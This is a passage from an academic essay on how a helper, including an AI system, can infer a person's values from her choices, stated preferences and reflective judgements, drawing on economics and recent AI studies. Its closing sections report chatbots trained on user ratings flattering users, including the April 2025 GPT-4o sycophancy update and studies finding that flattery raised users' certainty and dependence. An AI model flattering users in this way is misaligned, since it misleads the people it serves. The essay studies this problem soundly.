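Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, works out how much we can learn by comparing a person's ordinary choices with those she makes after a prompt to deliberate. The prompt draws her attention to one kind of consequence, such as long-term benefit, without giving her new facts. Ertemel assumes that her choices are consistent within each condition, and that if the prompt reverses her choice between two options, the newly chosen option is better in the respect the prompt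 emphasised.

Suppose the woman ordinarily ranks the doughnut first, crisps second and salad last. In the long term, the salad is best for her and the crisps are worst. After a prompt to think about the long term, she may switch to the salad or stay with the doughnut, but she can't switch to the crisps, since they are worse than the doughnut both in the long term and in her ordinary ranking. If, as the prompts become stronger, she gives up the doughnut and later returns to it, either she is choosing inconsistently or the prompts did something other than direct her attention to the long term.

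Ertemel derives these precise predictions mathematically and doesn't test them on anyone. He also doesn't assume that a choice made after deliberation corrects a mistake. If the woman switches to the salad, an observer who accepts his assumptions learns that the long-term benefit made the difference. But the observer can't tell from the two choices whether she undervalued that benefit in her earlier choice or the prompt made her overvalue it.

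### Two responses in economics

Economists who advise governments have to judge whether a tax or a pension rule would make people better off, even when those people choose inconsistently. Behavioural welfare economics is the study of how to make that judgement.

In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is better for a person from her choices without deciding which choices are mistakes. Their rule is that x is better than y for her if she never chooses y when x is available. This must hold under all the conditions in which she might choose, whatever the time of day, the order of the menu, or other features that may influence her but that the economist doesn't count as part of the options. Suppose the woman orders salad when she chooses a day ahead but takes the doughnut at the counter. By this rule, neither is better. But if she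 never takes a stale sandwich when either is available, both are better than the sandwich.

The resulting ranking may leave some pairs of options unranked, but it never contains a cycle. If it put x above y, y above z, and z above x, she could not choose anything from a menu of all three, and people do choose something. So there is always at least one option with no other ranked above it, and an adviser who picks that option does not contradict a settled pattern in her choices.

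The rule gives the least guidance where people most need advice. It doesn't rank the doughnut and the salad, or the two baskets of coffee and tea. It can also count a mistake as good for someone because he always makes it. If the smoker smokes at every opportunity, the rule ranks smoking as better for him than not smoking, however much he wishes he could stop. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood her options, which would let them discard Romeo's choice. But someone then has to decide what counts as misunderstanding, and also which features of a situation to leave out of the options. If he treats the other fruit in the basket as irrelevant to Erna's choice, he will conclude that her choices conflict when she is only being polite.

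Other economists try to remove the mistakes. They build a model of how people's choices depart from their preferences, estimate the size of the distortion, and calculate what the person would have chosen without it. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed this in 2001 for medical decisions, where patients may react too strongly to losses and give the wrong weight to probabilities. In the doughnut case, an economist would estimate that the woman gives later benefits a weight of 0.4, replace it with 1, and conclude that she really prefers the salad by 10 to 6.

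Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this "preference purification" in their 2016 article, and argue that it depends on an unsupported picture of the mind. It treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, whose consistent preferences would appear if the shell stopped distorting them. In their example, a man in a cafeteria takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. Even with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, he might reason perfectly and still want the cake more when it is in front of him. Good reasoning alone doesn't determine what he would choose, so there may be no hidden preference for the economist to recover.

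This is a strong objection to replacing 0.4 with 1. The woman who cares less about this afternoon than about this minute has made no error of fact or logic, and an economist who corrects her is relying on his own view of how much the afternoon should matter. The objection is much weaker when the mistake is about facts. The man who is about to mix petrol with his tonic wants gin, and we can know this without imagining a rational agent inside him with a complete ranking of drinks.

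Temptation is an intermediate case. Beth took a long route around the doughnut shop, which is some evidence that she herself sees the temptation of doughnuts as something to guard against. If she does, a helper who removes its influence is following her view and not just his own. But he has to be fairly sure that she didn't take that route for another reason, such as looking for noodles.

### Inferring values that she has never acted on

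Even an observer who interprets every choice correctly will see only a small part of what a person cares about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had to run away from one. An AI system that learned only from his behaviour would have to infer this from other things he has done. He calls this the value generalization problem. It becomes more serious as a system becomes able to bring about more outcomes, including ones that have never happened before.

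De Font-Reaulx uses "value" for anything a person would judge good or bad if she encountered it, and says readers may substitute "desire" or "preference". A preference for avoiding scorpions counts, even though it isn't central to most people's lives.

Statistics can predict some of a person's preferences. A music service can predict that a listener will like a band she has never heard, because many people with similar tastes like it. This method works badly for preferences that depend on someone's personal circumstances, and not at all for events without precedent. Yet people easily make predictions in such cases. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He presumably wants to stay healthy and uninjured, and a scorpion would threaten that.

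De Font-Reaulx proposes that an AI system should reason in the same way. Many of the things people want are means to other things they want, so it can infer unknown preferences from known ones. In his formula, the value of an outcome o to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is what o is worth to her in itself, and each impact is the difference she thinks o makes to some other outcome x. If x either happens or doesn't, the impact equals

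[V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)],

where P is the probability as she sees it.

His example is Miriam, who is considering a flu vaccination. Suppose having flu would be 100 units worse for her than not having it, and she thinks the vaccine would reduce her risk from 15 to 5 per cent. The impact is −100 × −0.10 = 10. If the injection itself is slightly unpleasant, worth −2, being vaccinated is worth 8 to her. A helper can calculate this without observing her behaviour. If she believed she was already immune, the impact would be zero and she would have no reason to get vaccinated.

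An ordinary reward function can't represent this structure. A program that observes Miriam getting vaccinated may infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself, which gives it no reason to predict that she will wash her hands or avoid a coughing colleague. It could predict both if it inferred that she got vaccinated to avoid getting sick. Similarly, a program could infer that people want to avoid catastrophes nobody has experienced, because these would destroy so many things that people are known to care about.

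The proposal is less helpful for inferring values from actions. If Miriam gets the injection and avoiding flu is her only reason, the helper can infer that flu is more than 20 units worse for her than health, since otherwise a 10-point reduction in risk would not outweigh the unpleasantness. But she may have gone to protect her grandmother, or because her employer required it. The helper therefore has to know some of her values and beliefs already, which was also the problem in the doughnut example. The formula also assumes that she connects means and ends sensibly. Someone who is terrified of flu may refuse the vaccine because she hates needles, without comparing the two.

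De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, which seems too strong. The formula explains why someone who loves the cello wants new strings and a quiet flat, but not why she loves the cello and her sister doesn't. Her love of the cello belongs in r, and a helper can't derive it from her other values unless she plays only as a means to something else.

He leaves open what a system should do about preferences that rest on false beliefs. Suppose a man wants to smoke only because he thinks smoking barely affects his health. The formula gives smoking a positive value because it uses the man's own probabilities. If the system replaces them with accurate ones and changes nothing else, the value becomes negative. The system can calculate both values, but it still has to decide whether to bring him cigarettes.

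## What do a person's own statements show about what she values?

A helper who sees Miriam get a flu vaccination can't tell whether she did it for her own sake or her grandmother's, but he can ask her. He can also ask about things she has never had the chance to choose, such as a drug that is not yet on sale. Her answers, like her choices, are evidence of what she values, but the two can mislead him in different ways.

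### Ways of asking

Nearly everyone says that health, money and friends matter, so a helper usually needs to know how much of one thing a person would give up for another. *Patient preferences for drug therapy in inflammatory arthritis*, a plan for reviewing studies of arthritis patients, sorts the usual methods into four groups. The groups include rating methods, in which a patient marks on a labelled scale how strongly she wants something, and ranking methods, in which she puts several things in order or picks the best and the worst. In a discrete choice experiment, she chooses repeatedly between imaginary treatments that differ in, say, side effects and how often she must take them. A statistician estimates from her choices how much each feature matters to her.

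Indifference methods, the remaining group, are used to find the point at which she can't decide between two options. Suppose an interviewer asks her to imagine choosing between 20 more years with arthritis and a shorter life in full health. If she can't decide when the healthy life lasts 15 years, her life with arthritis scores 15/20, or 0.75, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. He could instead offer her an imaginary treatment that will either cure her or kill her at once. If she can't decide when the risk of death is 10 per cent, her life with arthritis scores 0.90. The second score may be higher only because dying at once frightens her more than dying five years early, so neither score is a pure measure of how bad she finds arthritis.

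### Happiness and the other things people want

Economists have used hypothetical choices to find out whether people want anything besides happiness. In "What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?" (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked people which of two options they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. For example, one job paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while another paid $140,000 but allowed only six. The two answers agreed about 83 per cent of the time, though the figure varied considerably with the scenario and the wording. When people chose against their predicted happiness, it was partly because of how they expected the options to affect their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status.

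A hedonist can regard the other 17 per cent as mistakes, at least when the choice affects nobody else. On a theory based on values, a woman may be choosing well if she takes a job because it gives her a sense of purpose, even though she expects another job would make her happier. The survey can't show which view is right, and she may also be wrong about which job would make her happier.

*What Do People Want?*, a 2025 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, analyzes over a million hypothetical choices by 3,358 people, covering 126 aspects of well-being. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much people cared about gaining one more point on each aspect, on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, a woman to whom a point of health matters twice as much as a point of excitement would give up almost two points of excitement for one of health. Family well-being,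 financial security and health mattered most. The researchers suggest that theories of well-being may pay too much attention to abstract things such as happiness and life satisfaction.

That conclusion may not follow. People may want money and health largely because they expect to be happier with them, which is consistent with hedonism. They may also care about their family's well-being for the family's sake rather than their own, just as Raibley's dissident protests for her country's sake.

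The study also found that people differed a great deal in what they wanted, but that the differences were within demographic groups and not between them. A helper could therefore learn little about what a person wants from her age or sex. This is some evidence against Railton's prediction that similar people will tend to have similar values, though he may have had more specific similarities in mind. How people rated their lives at the time did help to explain the differences, so the same person might well answer differently after a pay rise or an illness.

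### What people say they would pay

People tend to name higher sums when they only imagine paying than when they have to pay. Economists call this hypothetical bias. Some definitions collected in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) cover any gap between the two sums, while others cover only overstatement. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) combined 77 studies and found an average bias of 21 per cent, which means that people say they would pay about 121 euros for a product when they would really pay 100.

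Other reviews have found larger gaps. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 studies, found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. These studies used contingent valuation, which economists often apply to things nobody sells, such as cleaner air. Respondents may find it hard to price something they have never bought. Kanya et al. (2019) reviewed studies of services and products generally and found that stated sums averaged 3.2 times the actual ones. Their pooled ratio was only 1.79, so a few extreme results probably account for much of the higher figure.

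The bias does not always appear. In *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ*, Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler (2025) compared real and hypothetical investment decisions by more than 2,100 German and French investors. Those making hypothetical decisions were not willing to pay significantly more for a sustainable investment than those making real ones.

If a woman overstated what she would pay for everything by a fifth, a helper could still learn which of two things she wanted more. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people overstate more for expensive and specialist products. Suppose she says she would pay 130 euros for a handmade lamp and 115 for a kettle. If she is overstating by 30 per cent for the lamp and 5 per cent for the kettle, she would really pay 100 for the lamp and about 110 for the kettle, so her answers give the wrong order. Asking less directly doesn't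 seem to help. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, in which people choose between products rather than name a sum, overstated the true price more, although marketing researchers had assumed these methods were more accurate.

Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, found that several survey techniques make people less likely to overstate what they would pay. An interviewer can warn people beforehand that most of them overstate, which is called cheap talk. He can tell them their answers may affect a real decision. Or he can ask afterwards how sure they are, and count a yes only if they are confident.

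All these studies treat what a person pays as the true figure. A shopkeeper setting a price should do the same, but a helper who wants to know what a person values has less reason to. If someone says a clean river is worth 50 euros a year to her but gives 25 when the collector calls, she may have exaggerated. She may also be short of money that week, or hope that her neighbours will pay.

### The wish to look good

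A person may also adjust her answers to make a good impression. In a study published in 2003, Christopher Leggett and colleagues asked visitors to Fort Sumter, a historic site in South Carolina, what they would pay for the trip. People interviewed face to face named sums about a quarter higher than people who filled in the form on their own. Both groups visited the same site, so the most likely explanation is that visitors didn't want to seem stingy in front of the interviewer.

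Respondents may worry less about how they look to others if they answer in private or are asked what other people would pay. The second method relies on them consulting their own feelings to answer. Neither method helps if a person also wants to look good to herself. People like to think they put family first, which may have raised the weight of family well-being in *What Do People Want?*, even though they answered online. But financial security also ranked near the top, and caring so much about it is less flattering, so the wish to look good can't explain the whole result.

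### Preferences that depend on the question

In each of these faults, the person has a preference but reports it badly. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that a person may have no settled preference to report. They offered people pairs of bets that were worth nearly the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, which averages $3.95. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, which averages $3.94.

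People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. Suppose one of them prices the safer bet at $3.90 and the long shot at $6. She prefers the safer bet to the long shot, which she values the same as $6. She also prefers $6 to $3.90, which she values the same as the safer bet, so her rankings form a circle. The first experiment used imaginary bets, but Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino, so the lack of real stakes can't explain them.

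Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people use a different method for each question. To set a price, they start from the $16 they could win and don't lower it enough to account for the poor odds. To choose, they pay more attention to how likely they are to win. Psychologists call such preferences constructed because people work them out when asked, and the result depends on the question. A helper who asked only one question would get a definite answer and might never suspect that the other question would have led to a conflicting one.

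These reversals don't show that people construct all their preferences on the spot. The students had probably never thought about these bets before, and the two were about equally good. Few of them would have reversed a preference for a $10 note over a $5 note. The cellist has thought for years about whether she would give up playing, so her answer should depend less on how someone asks.

### Choices against a written instruction

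A person who lets a machine act for her can show it her past choices or tell it what she wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two. In its example of how telling can fail, a traveller asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which she had not thought to rule out.

The experiment had 267 American subjects. Each first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, which are gambles with stated prizes and odds. She then wrote a prompt telling an AI how to choose for her. She had to spend at least a minute on it and could look back at her choices as she wrote. Next, she made 13 more choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would use them to score the AI. Her bonus might come from a lottery the AI had picked for her, so she had a reason to write a useful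 prompt.

The researchers gave one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 her first 13 choices and another copy her prompt. The copy with the choices correctly predicted 74 per cent of her later ones, and the copy with the prompt predicted 71 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference. A copy with no information about her predicted 65 per cent, because some lotteries were plainly better than others. A copy given only two choices did as well as the one with the prompt, if those choices were between lotteries that were hard to compare or that tend to provoke inconsistent answers. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, did about as well as the AI, predicting 75 per cent.

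Ellis and Huang think that the subjects mainly had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote a description of each subject based on her first 13 choices, another copy of Claude used it to correctly predict 73 per cent of her later choices. So words can convey this information, though Claude got it from her choices and not from anything she said. Claude's descriptions were also more than six times as long as the subjects' own. The subjects may have written so little because people rarely need to explain how they choose between lotteries. They might do better at describing the kind of holiday they like.

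The results differed widely between people. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of the subjects and prompts for 28 per cent, and the rest did equally well with either. The subjects had to pick one of the two copies to act for them. Of those for whom it made a difference, 56 per cent picked the better one, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most of them picked the copy they believed was better, but their beliefs were often wrong.

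Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the subject chose next. This is a fair test of prediction, but it can't show whether her choices or her words are the better guide to what is good for her, because it scores predictions only against her choices. Suppose a smoker writes "never buy me cigarettes" and then buys a packet on each of the next ten days, as he did on the ten days before. An AI that copies his purchases will score 100 per cent and an AI that follows his instruction will score zero, whether or not smoking is good for him. If the researchers scored both against what he says next week, the AI that follows his instruction would probably do better, but that wouldn't show that his words are the better guide to what is good for him.

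The same difficulty affects one of the experiment's main results. Many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $40, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $40 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, does not allow this, because the second pair of odds is the first pair divided by four. The economist Maurice Allais made such patterns famous. Each additional pattern of this kind in a subject's first 13 choices lowered the accuracy of the copy given her prompt by about 4.1 points, but lowered the accuracy of the copy given her choices by only 2.6. For subjects who showed no such pattern, the two copies were about equally accurate.

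If these patterns are mistakes, the copy with the choices did better partly because it was better at predicting mistakes. But the patterns may instead reflect a reasonable liking for certainty, in which case the copy was better at serving what people want. People who show these patterns disagree about whether they are mistakes. When Allais put similar questions to Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, Savage's first answers broke the theory's rules. On reflection, Savage decided that he had made an error, while Allais thought the first answers were perfectly reasonable. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when their statements and choices differ.

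### Interviews that ask for reasons

A person writing a short instruction has to guess what the helper needs to know, but an interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, proposes questions meant to separate what a person values from what she does only for its results. He starts with what she pays attention to when she chooses. Suppose the cellist says that she looks for chances to play with other people. Edelman would ask for recent examples, since someone who really looks for such chances should remember some she took and some she passed up. He would then ask whether she would be glad to get the same benefits without playing, or to have a clone go to rehearsals in her place. A driver, by contrast, watches the road to avoid crashing and would happily let a machine do it. If the cellist would still want to do the playing herself, she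 probably values it for its own sake.

Edelman reports that these tests almost always agree with one another, but he gives no data. In his own example, Janet takes a soul-crushing job because it is the only way to feed her children. Edelman counts the job as an expression of her values if she considered many different ways of taking responsibility for her family, but not if she was desperately looking for any work that paid. He is right about the job, which she may hate either way, but she surely values feeding her children, however narrow her search was. Edelman also admits that his method demands more introspection and verbal skill than a record of purchases does, and that the answers are much harder to verify.

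In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman turned this idea into an automated interview called Moral Graph Elicitation. They recruited 500 people, chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and politics. Each picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and said what the chatbot should consider when replying. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant. If she began with a slogan, it asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, when she had lived by that herself, or whom she admired for doing so. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of what she attends to when she acts on the value. The cards can show that two people mean different things by "honesty", such as taking care to separate fact from speculation or trying to speak from the heart.

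In the second stage, GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one participant's value to another's, and participants voted on whether the person in each story had become wiser. The researchers combined these votes into a graph of 85 values. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of the participants said they felt well represented, and participants typically said they now had a clearer idea of what was important to them. Those who had begun with ideological statements were as likely as the others to say their values expressed what they cared about.

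These are encouraging results for a process that usually took about 15 minutes. But a person can feel well represented by a flattering description that has never guided anything she did, and nobody checked the participants' accounts of their past choices. The interview also asked how to answer someone else's question, so the cards are better evidence of how participants think one should treat other people than of what would be good for the participants themselves. The votes about wisdom are weaker evidence still, because the researchers had GPT-4 write each story so that the change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that a convincing story might sway people. They could measure this by giving some participants a story in which the same change runs in the opposite direction.

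### Do such conversations uncover values or create them?

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that learns one person's standards through conversation. In their first study, 21 participants watched a simple computer agent pick apples in an orchard it shared with others, and explained whether it was behaving respectfully. The system used a language model to guess which features of the behaviour each participant was relying on, suggest others she might consider, and ask what she thought of them. It also asked her about the example for which its prediction was least certain. The system then used the whole conversation as a personal reward model, a program that judges new behaviour by her standards. In the second study, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

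After the conversation, each participant judged 50 scenarios herself, and the researchers tested the system on some of them. In the orchard study it matched her judgement 68 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a version that used her explanations but left out the reflective questions. (These figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful behaviour.) In the driving study the scores were 65 and 53 per cent, though with nine people that gap is very uncertain. Collecting more of a participant's judgements sometimes worked better than conversation. A small neural network trained on 30 of each participant's judgements scored 59 per cent in the orchard study but 79 per cent in the driving study.

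Blair and colleagues take the gain as evidence that reflection helps people communicate what they want. But they also report that the system's suggestions "actively shaped" participants' definitions of respect. Since participants judged the test scenarios after the conversation, the system may have scored well partly because its suggestions had shaped the standards they used. Railton warned of this effect when he said that asking people about their preferences tends to change those preferences.

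Many of the participants may have had no finished definition of respect for the conversation to change. Blair and colleagues cite the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who asked in the title of a 1991 article on eliciting values, "Is There Anything in There?" He discussed the view that people hold firm values only about fairly basic or familiar matters and have to work out what these imply for anything new. On that view, a participant already dislikes trespassing and likes tidiness when she considers the orchard, and the conversation helps her apply those values to a computer agent. She thereby discovers what her values imply, even though the resulting definition is new.

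The interviewer can still push her towards one of several definitions that would fit her older values equally well. If the result of a conversation explains choices she made before it, that is a good sign that the conversation has uncovered something. If the cellist says after an interview that she values playing with others, and she has turned down solo engagements for years to keep a place in a quartet, the interviewer can't have put the idea into her head. It is also a good sign if she rejects some of the interviewer's suggestions, as when one participant in the orchard study kept their original view.

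The result should also stay the same with a different interviewer and after time has passed. The women in Virginia formed a taste in posters by writing down their reasons, but that taste apparently did not last. Blair and colleagues could test whether their system creates standards by having it suggest to a random half of the participants that a respectful agent picks up litter before apples. If only that half cared about the litter a month later, the suggestion must have created the standard. Some of those participants might still defend it as an improvement on what they thought before.

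## Which evidence should a helper trust when a person's choices and considered judgement disagree?

Suppose the cellist says she wants to practise in the evenings, but her phone shows she usually watches two hours of short videos instead. She may be describing the musician she would like to be, or she may mean what she says and watch the videos out of a habit she would be glad to lose. A helper who has both her statement and the record must decide which to act on. Researchers have studied such disagreements mainly on social media, where they can compare what people say they want with exact records of what they do.

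### How much screen time do people not want?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured how much more people use social media than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not immediately override a limit they had reached. Without being paid to, 78 per cent of this group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Being able to set limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. To be able to set limits for another three weeks, the average participant would forgo a payment of $4.20.

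Some participants, chosen in a separate random draw, received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others while the payments lasted, and still 12 minutes a day less between three and six weeks afterwards. This suggests that social media is habit-forming, so a lapse today makes another more likely tomorrow. Using a model that includes this effect, Allcott and colleagues estimate that participants would have spent 48 minutes a day less on the apps, or 31 per cent, without self-control problems. The experiment measured 22 of those minutes directly, while the rest depend on the model's assumptions. The surveys also helped participants set limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect that limits offered without this help would have had a smaller effect.

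In these results, what people chose for the next day conflicted with what they chose when that day came. Describing this as a conflict between words and choices would be misleading, because keeping a limit for twelve weeks is also a choice, and economists usually trust what people will give up money for.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, shows how much people differed. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent expressed no wish to change how much they used their phones. A company that cut everyone's time by a third would help some of its users but only annoy many others.

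People can also use something more than they want to and still be better off for having it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of what users gain from individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Paying people to cut back raised an index of their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. It had no statistically significant effect on their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. A hedonist may therefore doubt that the extra 48 minutes did much harm. On a theory based on values, they could matter a great deal to the cellist if she would otherwise have spent them playing.

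### Posts people react to and posts they want

In early 2023, Twitter chose posts for each user largely by predicting how she would react to them, for example by replying or by lingering for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether people wanted the posts this system picked. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts the system would have shown her and the ten newest posts from accounts she followed. They showed her these posts in random order and asked, for each one, whether she wanted to see more like it.

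Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with its system for picking posts than without it. Overall, users rated the posts it picked slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political posts lower, by 0.18. Those posts expressed far more anger than the newest political posts, by 0.75 standard deviations. So time spent was a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted in general, but a poor guide for political posts.

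Milli and colleagues then picked the ten posts that each user said she most wanted. These posts were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. They had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, half of which the system had picked for engagement, so a company with millions of posts might do better. A calm, one-sided feed may also be good for the person reading it, even if it harms other people by making public debate worse.

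Making a feed more pleasant doesn't have to make it less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made toxic posts and the most prolific posters less prominent, and constructive discussion more prominent. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

Some of a person's actions are also better evidence of her values than others. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how important 19 basic values were to them, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. People tended to follow accounts that expressed their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking promoted from those accounts correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15).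 When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats, but positive and very small for Republicans.

The researchers think replies may be responsible. The values expressed in posts that people liked or reposted matched their own fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People often reply to a post because they object to it, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers have not tested it causally, and their data on users' own reactions came from only 149 people. Still, a helper who can see only what someone does would be wise to pay more attention to the people she follows than to the people she argues with.

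### Why a longer visit can mean a smaller benefit

A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. Should the host refill it? The guest may love crisps, or he may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of a website whose owners want to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay.

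In the model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Whenever an item grips her impulsive side, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to stay, and it also decides whether to open the site at all. Let v be the average value of an item to her reflective side while she still wants more, and W the value of what she could be doing instead. After each item there is a probability q that she still wants more, and each item has a probability p of gripping her impulsive side. On average she wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. She then sees another p/(1 − p) items that she doesn't want, and loses W on each. So

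expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the expected benefit is negative, she stays away. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are:

| Chance that an item grips her (p) | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

If the owners make their items steadily more gripping, her visits get longer until she suddenly stops using the site. Her visits are longest just before she quits, when p is about 0.91, and she gains nothing from them.

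The owners can't tell from the length of her visits whether they are helping her. Suppose they had instead found items that held her interest longer, raising q to 8/9 and leaving p at zero. Her visits would also have grown from five items to nine, but her benefit would have risen from 10 to 18 rather than falling to 6.

Gripping items aren't always bad for her, since an item that is hard to leave may also be more worth seeing. If v = 3 + 0.8p, her benefit is greatest when p is 0.5, where it reaches 11, slightly more than if nothing gripped her. But the longest visits, of nearly 19 items, are still worth nothing to her.

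Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are what the user really wants. That is reasonable for someone who pays for a tool to limit her use. It is less reasonable for someone who was raised to think all idle amusement is a sin, and who on reflection would count a delightful hour as a loss. They also model opening the site as a reflective decision, which would make it better evidence of what she wants than watching one more video. But over 70 per cent of the participants in the screen-time experiment said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, which doesn't sound like a reflective decision.

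### Chatbots and the wish for approval

Companies that make chatbots can ask people which answers they like, which may seem closer to asking for their considered judgement. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The company then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, such methods commonly assume that the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its worth to the person choosing. In the simplest version, if two answers are worth a and b to her, she picks the first with probability

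1/(1 + e^(b − a)).

Suppose a woman asks for comments on her business plan. A candid answer is worth 5 to her and a flattering one only 3, but the pleasure of reading the flattering one makes it seem worth 6. She will pick the flattering answer 73 per cent of the time. The reward model learns that flattering answers are better, because her choices don't distinguish how useful an answer is from how pleasant it is to read.

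Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Some testers had thought the new model seemed slightly "off", but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company released it anyway because users in a trial had rated it well. OpenAI's managers thus chose to trust many quick ratings over a few people's considered judgement.

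The mistake was more serious because, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports, OpenAI had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In a study of such advice, "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence" (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Participants who received flattering answers became more certain that they had been in the right and less willing to make peace. These participants also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

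A person who refuses to apologise may be right. But the researchers assigned flattery at random, so the people who received it were, on average, no more in the right than the others, and the merits of their quarrels don't explain their greater certainty. The experiments measured only what participants intended to do soon afterwards, and some may have made peace the following week anyway.

Asking people to rate answers more objectively probably wouldn't help. In "Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence" (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues found that people saw chatbots that agreed with their political views as unbiased, and chatbots that challenged those views as highly biased.

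### Asking again when the results are in

A company could instead ask for the rating later. Suppose the woman with the business plan compares the two answers again after six months of trading, when the compliments no longer affect her. She now values the candid answer at 5 and the flattering one at 3, and picks the candid answer 88 per cent of the time. Wilson and colleagues used the same idea when they telephoned the women in Virginia three and a half weeks after the women had chosen their posters.

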